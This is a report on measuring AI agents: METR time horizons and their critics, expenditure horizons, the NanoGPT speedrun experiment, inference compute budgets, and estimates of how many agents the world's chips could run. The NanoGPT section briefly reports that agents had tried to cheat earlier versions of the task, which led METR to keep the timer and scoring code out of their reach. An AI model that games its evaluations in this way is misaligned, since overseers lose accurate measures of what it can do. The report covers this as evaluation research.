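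The update of 20 November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. An earlier LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, had found the same rate using Time Horizon 1.1, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

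The new figures don't fit neatly on the same trend line as the old ones. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours. The change of tasks could easily explain the difference, given how far the previous change moved GPT-5's measured horizon. For the same reason, 27 hours on the new tasks and 12 hours on the old ones aren't directly comparable.

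### How good are the human times?

Task length is measured by how long people take, so any error in their times carries over to the agents' time horizons. The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

Cost is an obvious reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour (2 × 50 × 32) and easily cost more than a million dollars. Each doubling of the horizon roughly doubles that cost.

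In November 2026, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). If the people METR hired were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a four-hour horizon could really be anything from 1.7 to 9 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every agent's horizon by that factor, leaving the ratios between the horizons unchanged.

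ErnestScribbler also accounted for people who tried a task and failed, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves these people out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. If stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short by a larger factor than for easier tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

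*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a different benchmark, notes that METR let people use language models on the tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in its suite. That would have shortened their times and pushed the horizons down. Like the missing failures, this makes the agents look less capable, whereas the newcomer's lack of context makes them look more capable. Nobody seems to have established which effect is larger.

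It is also unclear whether human time measures how difficult a task is for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

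Time horizons rose through most of that flat stretch between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour. Some of the growth in those two years may therefore have required little improvement in ability. This can't explain the growth since then, because horizons were already above 30 minutes.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes an ambiguity in the 80% horizon. It could mean the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks. Suppose that half the tasks of some length are average and the agent has an 80% chance on each. A quarter are unusually easy, at 98%, and a quarter are unusually hard, at 25%. The agent then completes only 71% of the tasks, because the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. The two meanings give the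 same horizon at 50%, but at 80% they differ by about a factor of ten on the essay's estimate, and METR's figure is close to the first, more generous one. Someone giving an agent a week's worth of miscellaneous tasks would care about the second.

The essay also argues that METR's data fit several growth curves about equally well. However, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends on models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. The disagreement mainly affects forecasts, rather than estimates of what agents can do today.

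### Passing the test and doing the job

METR's programs check whether code works, but a colleague would also check whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that, in one comparison, human maintainers rejected half the code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the projects' conventions.

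Even a modest rejection rate shortens a horizon considerably. If reviewers reject one in five of the passing results from the agent with the four-hour horizon, it must pass the tests 62.5% of the time to have half its work accepted. The formula puts that pass rate at tasks of about 2.2 hours. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work whatever its length, there would be no horizon, since even an agent that passed every test would have only half its work accepted. That conclusion is too harsh in general. Reviewers would probably find less to object to in short tasks, and maintainers also reject people's code, so a fair comparison would hold the human work to the same standard.

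Automatic scoring also limits which tasks METR can include, and this may be the more fundamental problem. Companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. This works best when software can check the answers, and METR has required the same of its tasks. Its suite therefore consists largely of the work that current training suits best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose correctness is harder to check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with time horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

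### Work that needs judgment

METR had begun to use tasks that are harder to check before its November update. In early September, METR (2026) used several to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. In one, called Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Another was a collection of conceptual arguments, and a third was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. These tests only supplemented information from Anthropic, the model's developer, which included scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. Three weeks later, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including the conceptual arguments and the training contest.

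In one of the judgment tasks in the November update, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Accounts of this second task seem to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR's grade for newer models such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

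Both are probably true, because a design can narrowly reach the standard that graders set for an acceptable attempt and still not be something METR would run. If so, models have improved a lot in a year at designing evaluations but haven't yet produced one that METR's researchers would want. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

It is much less clear how fast they are improving. Measuring a time horizon requires hundreds of clear successes or failures on tasks of many different lengths. Expert opinions on evaluation designs are slow to collect, and two experts may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who called the more creative tests a welcome change, wasn't surprised that models fall short on them.

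### The dispute over the chart

METR's chart of time horizons against model release dates may be the best-known picture of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The article disputes the conclusion many people draw from the chart that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

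The day after the November update, Naam (2026) published the strongest numerical criticism of the benchmark horizons, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how models perform in their own staff's work. Naam estimates that, by the benchmark method, the leading models on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios were 33 and 41.

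Part of that gap comes from Naam's method. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and it is almost exactly what METR reported in November for the 50% horizon, which should be several times longer than the 80% one. With the slope in the worked example, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours. The difference between the two horizons may be even larger for a real model. For Opus 4.6, a mirror of Wikipedia's article on METR gives first estimates of 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 14, which would turn 27 hours into about two. Compared with OpenAI's 12 minutes, the gap then shrinks from 133-fold to between 10- and 27-fold, which is still far too large to attribute to noise.

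Some of the remainder may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. METR tries to remove tasks with confusing instructions or broken scoring, but employees' requests can be infeasible or badly described. If a quarter of requests were like that at every length, no agent could succeed more than 75% of the time, and an 80% horizon wouldn't exist. An 80% figure from real work therefore depends heavily on how many bad requests the data contain. For a fair comparison, OpenAI or Google would need to measure how often their own engineers complete the same requests.

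METR concedes much of the critics' case. It says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs, because its test tasks suit a newcomer without context, come mainly from software, and are much "cleaner" than ordinary work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. It also found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and working to close it. They still disagree about whether the trend on clean tasks will carry over to messy ones, and how long that will take. Naam argues that it isn't doing so yet, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

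## Agents and experts given the same budget

Time horizons don't account for an agent's budget, but *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an older METR project, compared agents and people on equal budgets. It used seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training script run faster, and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The problems have continuous scores, so a person or agent can keep improving a solution until the time is up. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

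The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, and only the best one counted. The result therefore reflects what several experts can do in a day each, which may differ from what one expert can do in four days. The agents' early lead makes sense, since a person needs time to read unfamiliar code, while an agent can try a first idea within minutes.

In July 2026, METR still described agents as ahead of people at small budgets and behind at large ones, but the budget at which people overtake them has probably risen a lot since 2024. Given Kinniment and colleagues' results on coding and optimisation, a working day may no longer be enough for an expert to overtake an agent on problems like those in RE-Bench.

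### Score curves and what to read off them

In July 2026 METR published a catalogue of ways to compare an agent with a person on one task. All of these methods start from two curves, s_A(x) and s_H(x), which give the scores the agent and the person reach after each spends x. The budget x can be time or tokens, but money is usually the better choice because it can cover wages, tokens and the cost of running experiments.

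Here is an invented pair of curves, with x in dollars:

s_A(x) = 10x^(1/4)

s_H(x) = x^(3/4)

| Budget | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | 1 |
| $16 | 20 | 8 |
| $100 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent starts well, but a budget 16 times larger only doubles its score, while the person's score goes up eightfold.

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed budget. At $16 the agent beats the expert 20 to 8, but at $10,000 it loses 100 to 1,000, so which one wins depends on the budget the tester picks.

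Human-equivalent expenditure is the amount a person would have to spend to reach the agent's score. A person reaches a score of 20 when x^(3/4) = 20, which gives x = 20^(4/3), or about $54. So $16 spent on the agent is worth about $54 spent on a person. By the same calculation, $10,000 spent on the agent is worth only about $464 spent on a person.

The expenditure horizon is the largest equal budget at which the agent still matches or beats the person. Setting the two curves equal gives

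10x^(1/4) = x^(3/4), so x^(1/2) = 10 and x = $100.

If the agent becomes ten times cheaper, each dollar buys what ten did before. Its curve becomes 10(10x)^(1/4), or about 17.8x^(1/4), and its horizon rises only to 17.8², or about $316. The gain is small because most of the extra work falls on the flat part of the curve, where more spending achieves little. If the agent instead kept its old price but made better use of long runs, with a curve of 10x^(1/2), its horizon would be $10,000.

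METR warns that the horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. For example, a tenfold price cut would raise the improved agent's horizon from $10,000 to $1 million. Small errors in measuring either curve would have similarly large effects.

The horizon is also a poor guide to how much to spend on an agent. Spending up to the invented agent's $100 horizon saves nothing compared with paying a person. The largest saving, $38.50, comes from spending about $19.20, when the agent reaches a score that would cost $57.70 in human work. After that, the next dollar is better spent on a person, as long as that person can carry on from the agent's work as easily as from their own.

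Relative cost at a fixed score is the person's cost of reaching that score divided by the agent's. For a score of 20 it is 54 / 16, so the person costs 3.4 times as much. For a score of 10 the person costs 21.5 times as much, and for a score of 100 the agent costs 21.5 times as much. With curves like these, the agent's cost advantage depends on the score, so a company could advertise almost any ratio by choosing which score to report.

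The same approach works for comparing two AI models as assistants. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the eight-hour score of those with Opus, a speedup of 1.8. Everyone had one of the two models, so the speedup measures how much Fable improves on Opus, not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

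### When agents win at every budget

A hypothetical agent with the curve 10x^(3/4) scores ten times as high as the person at every budget. The curves never cross, so the agent has no finite expenditure horizon. There is also no largest saving, because each dollar spent on the agent replaces about $21.50 of human work and the saving keeps growing with the budget.

Human-equivalent expenditure can be hard to calculate in practice. Finding the human equivalent of $10,000 spent on this agent requires knowing what people achieve with $215,000. If no person could reach the agent's score at any price, there would be no equivalent. Pass marks set by people also stop being informative. According to METR, the system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with scores that a person reached after, say, 8 or 40 hours. A model that passes every mark could be slightly or vastly better than those people.

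Relative cost at a fixed score still works. The tester picks a score that people can reach, measures what it costs the person and the agent to reach it, and divides the person's cost by the agent's. For this agent the ratio is 21.5 at every score, because its curve is the person's curve with every cost divided by the same number. Testers can also still rank agents by their scores at a fixed budget, but they can't tell from a tenfold lead in score how much human work the agent replaces.

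The horizon's disappearance would itself be important. METR notes that if agents beat people at every budget across all of frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

### The NanoGPT experiment

METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon with a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and each record builds on the previous one. From May 2024 to April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. The model is tiny by current standards, but some of the ideas have carried over to larger models. In a history of the contest, METR (2026) classed the third record as a breakthrough because developers later used its training method, Muon, for the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

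To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Together, the six took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14.5 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500. The cost of a 1% gain had stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

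Six models then worked alone from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 chips for experiments. METR kept the timer and the scoring code out of the agents' reach because agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of $0 because their apparent gains were noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 came second, with a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

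The contest's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, the gains were about 0.9% and 0.5%, which would cost $2,250 and $1,250 to achieve with human work. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data and described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One of the rejected tricks stopped training as soon as the model reached the target, which might easily fail on another run. Expenditure horizons leave out the cost of this kind of review, which GDPval's formula includes.

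The budgets weren't quite equal, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs, while METR counted only labour for people. Including the cost of the human contributors' chips would make little difference. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for their combined 25 records, less than a tenth of the value of their time. Making the agents cheaper would also change little. At $2,500 per 1%, a gain of 1.5% is worth $3,750 of human work, so Opus 4.8's horizon couldn't have exceeded $3,750 even if it had cost nothing to run. Its measured horizon was already close to that limit, so only better ideas could have raised it much further.

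The assumed cost of human work matters a great deal more.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

From the second row to the third, the human cost rises fourfold and the horizons rise by roughly the same factor. This happens once an agent's curve has flattened, because its horizon is then what it would cost people to match its total gain. In the first row, people are cheap enough to overtake the agents before the agents have found anything substantial, and GPT-5.5 comes out ahead of the other agents.

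METR's figure of $2,500 for the human cost is probably too low. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, which METR left out. That is about 28 hours for each of the person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that contributors reported. If this is typical, the human cost is about twice METR's figure, and the horizons of the two best agents should roughly double, though they would still be a tiny fraction of $250,000.

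Running a $1,000 agent ten times would not produce ten times the gain, according to METR, which compares the problem to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the lower branches, most of the apples it can reach are gone by its second run, while a person with a ladder can keep picking. GPT-5.5, for example, produced about 650 variants of its solution, largely permutations of a few settings.

The starting point also affects the comparison. METR first tried an older record, but the models recalled improvements that people had made since, and Opus 4.7 wrote about applying "known speedrun improvements". Starting from record 78 avoided this problem, because no model's output showed recall of later records. But that record already included some work by AI, so agents had fewer easy gains left to find.

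The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the experiment left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The horizons therefore cover slightly older models on one problem, and newer models may well do better.

### How much the agents may compute

Many benchmarks stop agents at a token limit that testers chose when models gained little from longer runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that tests with such limits now understate what agents can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models had much larger budgets than usual and could submit an answer up to 999 times. The table shows the average gain for six models on five benchmarks.

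| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

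Scores on the software benchmarks rose little partly because the usual limits were already high. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where a limit 600 times larger made almost no difference. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens.

Some of these gains come from extra guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without it. Even without this feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. A real user would have to know which answer to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

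Newer models make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that new generations improve mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens on tasks that older models could solve. In the invented example, this pattern is closer to a change from x^(1/4) to x^(1/2) than to a price cut, so expenditure horizons could grow much faster than prices fall.

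AISI and the security company Irregular saw a similar change in hacking tests. Until late 2025, many models got stuck and wasted any extra budget, but more recent ones can productively use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. According to an AISI post quoted in METR's catalogue, the institute kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens because agents without one succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

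People's scores also depend on how much time they expect to have. METR points out that someone who expects to work for a week will start differently from someone who expects to work for a day. Stopping the person who planned for a week after one day would understate what a person can do in a day, so a fair test tells both people and agents their budgets in advance.

### The falling price of a given score

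Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls about 13-fold every year. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

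Individual price declines can be far from the average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold.

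Customers' bills may not fall nearly this fast. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price of any given model fell by about 10% a year. Quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, still far short of a 13-fold fall. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. The results probably differ because Epoch follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market, where many customers pay for something better or don't switch. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

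Even the full 13-fold fall in the cost of tokens would have a limited effect on how agents compare with people. It would raise the first invented agent's horizon by a factor of √13, from $100 to about $360. The effect on cost would be smaller for agents like those in the NanoGPT experiment. If tokens make up 20% of the cost and experiments the other 80%, the total would fall by only 18%.

### Choosing a measure

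A lab with a fixed sum to spend on one project needs only the scores of agents and people at that sum to choose between them. If it can divide the money, it should use agents up to the point of greatest saving and then switch to people. The expenditure horizon is more useful for judging how large a project an agent can take on alone before people become better value, and it should be reported with a range for the cost of human work.

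Human-equivalent expenditure is the most promising measure for predicting results on new tasks. If $16 spent on an agent were worth about $54 of human work on many different problems, an employer could guess how well the agent would do on a new problem without a trial. Nobody has shown that the figure holds across problems, and the NanoGPT results give some reason to doubt it, since the same agent can look valuable or nearly useless depending on how many easy improvements remain.

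For tracking progress over several years, relative cost at a fixed score is the safest measure because it still works after the crossover. Testers should choose the score, or preferably several scores, before seeing the results. Someone worried about misuse needs the agent's whole curve because, as McFadyen and colleagues note, the low end indicates what people with few resources could do and the high end indicates what a well-funded group could do.

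## How many agents the world's chips could run

A company that finds agents good value can run more of them until it runs out of chips. The supply of chips limits the number of agents however they start, even if an agent learns to copy itself. To estimate the limit, researchers divide the capacity available for inference by the capacity that one agent needs:

number of agents = available inference capacity / capacity per agent

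Capacity can be measured in arithmetic operations per second, tokens per day or bytes of memory, as long as the total and the amount per agent use the same unit. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from how much capacity they assume each agent needs. For one company's chips at one date, different ways of estimating that amount give totals from about 100,000 to 80 million workers.

### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

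In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate counted only tasks that AI could already do.

Epoch estimated from press reports that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. About 44% of that capacity, or 480,000 H100s, ran models for users, and the rest went to training and experiments. Chips rarely reach their top speed when running models, so Epoch assumed they ran at 5 to 30% of it, which gives about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

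ChatGPT's traffic gives a similar figure. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch added a quarter for other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models, bringing the total to 20 trillion. It combined this with the other estimate to get a median of 19 trillion.

The harder part is deciding how many tokens a person gets through in a day. Epoch took 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, which over an eight-hour day comes to

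380 × 60 × 8 / 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens.

Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 per worker gives about 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Epoch also used tasks that METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million combines both approaches.

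An older method ignores tokens and assumes that a digital worker needs as much computation as a human brain, often put at 10¹⁵ operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so OpenAI could run

10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 116,000 workers.

Epoch rounds the 116,000 to 100,000 and describes it as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only about 60-fold. Even that overstates the gap, because the 116,000 brains run around the clock, while the 7 million workers are assumed to work eight hours a day. Counting both in eight-hour days triples the 116,000 and cuts the gap to about 20-fold.

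The remaining gap arises because the brain is assumed to use more computation than GPT-5 for a day's thought. GPT-5 needs about 10¹⁷ operations or fewer to produce 240,000 tokens, the amount taken to represent a person's daily thinking. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 2.9 × 10¹⁹ in eight hours, at least 200 times as many. The brain method is the weakest of the three because it uses no information about the AI. If OpenAI halved the computation its model needs per token, it could run twice as many agents, but the brain-based count would stay the same. Estimates of the brain's computation are also very uncertain.

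The speed of thought isn't a solid basis either. Using the fast typist's 120 words a minute instead would give about 250 million workers from the same chips. METR's tasks are the best basis because we can count the tokens used per finished piece of work, but they are mainly software tasks, and the count leaves out everything GPT-5 couldn't do.

### Why memory limits the number of agents

Counting operations can also give a misleading estimate of how many agents the chips could run, because memory often runs short before processing power does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why, using the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 as an example.

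The model processes a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input at once, which takes mostly arithmetic, and stores intermediate results in a cache so that it doesn't have to reread everything for each new token. It then writes its output one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the session's cache from memory, and this fetching takes up most of the time in the second stage.

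Kimi's trillion weights occupy 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so it takes 0.87 milliseconds to read all the weights once. A single user could get at most about 1,150 tokens a second from a rack that costs millions of dollars. But every session on the rack can share the same read, so 870 sessions could in theory produce a total of more than 600,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and extra sessions only slow the others down.

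Sessions can't share their caches in the same way. Kimi's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token of context, which comes to 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. Agents accumulate long contexts because the program adds each action and its result to what the model has already read. A rack of newer GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory. With the weights loaded, it has room for about 72,000 sessions of 8,000 tokens each, or about 4,500 sessions of 128,000.

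Filling the rack would also make it slow. Fetching all 20.7 terabytes takes 36 milliseconds, so each session would get at most 28 tokens a second unless the operator used a technique such as having a smaller model guess several tokens ahead. Epoch assumes users expect at least 35 tokens a second.

Epoch AI applied this model, adjusted to fit tests on real hardware, to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per session, that is enough for about 570 million sessions with the shorter input or 14 million with the longer. The 40-fold difference comes entirely from the length of the input.

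The lower figure may be too pessimistic for agents, since it assumes that the model processes the whole input again for every request. An agent's next request mostly repeats the last one, so the model can reuse earlier processing stored in a cache. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that the cache already covers more than 95% of such input in *AgentX*, a benchmark built on long coding sessions. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* describes a session as alternating between requests to the model, tool use and idle periods. The chips can serve other users while an agent is using tools or idle, but the operator must still store the agent's cache during that time or rebuild it afterwards.

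With so many complications, measuring how many agents a system can serve is more reliable than calculating it. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a system and increases their number until the system misses set speed targets. It reports the result in agents per megawatt, because electricity is often scarcer than money. The result applies only to similar work, since *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance of arithmetic, memory and bandwidth an agent needs varies substantially between uses. The result also doesn't show whether the agents complete their tasks. A system could serve many agents quickly even if all of them failed, and SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* separates tests of whether hardware can serve an agent from tests of whether the agent completes its task.

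### Inference capacity grows faster than computing power

The importance of memory also explains why the number of agents the chips could run is growing faster than their raw speed. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a common format for running models, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

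The larger figure uses an index introduced in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which rates chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as by their arithmetic. Newer chips are better on all three, and the gains reinforce one another. Suppose a company runs Kimi on 72 older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and usually sit in servers of eight. If every server keeps its own copy of the model's weights, the nine copies fill 4.5 of the 5.8 terabytes available and leave room for about 280 sessions of 128,000 tokens. A rack of 72 GB300s needs only one copy because its chips are closely connected, and it has room for 4,500 sessions of that length. The newer chips can therefore hold 16 times as many sessions with 3.6 times the memory and roughly two and a half times the 8-bit speed.

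This advantage may not last. In Epoch's May 2026 model, the world's memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. As bandwidth catches up, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, so Epoch expected the capacity to run a fixed model to grow about 3.4-fold a year in the long run. At that rate, the number of agents multiplies by 12 over two years, compared with 21 at 4.6-fold a year.

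### From memory shipments to agents

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents that country could have by the end of 2027.

The estimate starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It is the number of GB300s, or equivalent chips, that projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 could supply, multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session.

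For example, a GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 288,000 terabytes would be enough for a million of them. The Kimi figures for long inputs are 14 million sessions on 3.4 million chips, or about four agents per chip. At that rate, the million chips could run about four million agents.

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that the world's chips could run an estimated 30 to 170 million agents at once on the leading models. Claude Fable 5 is at the bottom of the range, at 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. A Fable agent thus needs roughly 30 to 60 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent, but DeepSeek may be unable to do many of the jobs people want Fable for.

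The number of chips available is uncertain. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could keep some of the hardware out of use. Chipmakers don't publish sales figures for each product, so Epoch AI, in its work on the supply chain, has to infer volumes from revenue and average prices.

### Converting agents into full-time workers

Li and Bye also convert agents into full-time workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops supplies the hours of

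168 / 40 = 4.2 workers.

| Model | Agents at once | Full-time workers, by hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | 126–252 million |
| Leading models, full range | 33–171 million | 140–720 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the low end of the range would exceed their combined hours.

This conversion counts only hours, as Li and Bye acknowledge. An agent that finishes a report in ten minutes and one that spends all week repeating a failed command each count as 4.2 workers. The conversion also assumes another task is always waiting. If people only give agents work during office hours and the agents finish by the evening, the factor drops from 4.2 to 1.

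Adjusting for speed can change the result far more. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million digital employees, but says they would produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people, because they write 10 to 100 times faster. It estimates that they would have little or no advantage in work that involves clicking through ordinary software.

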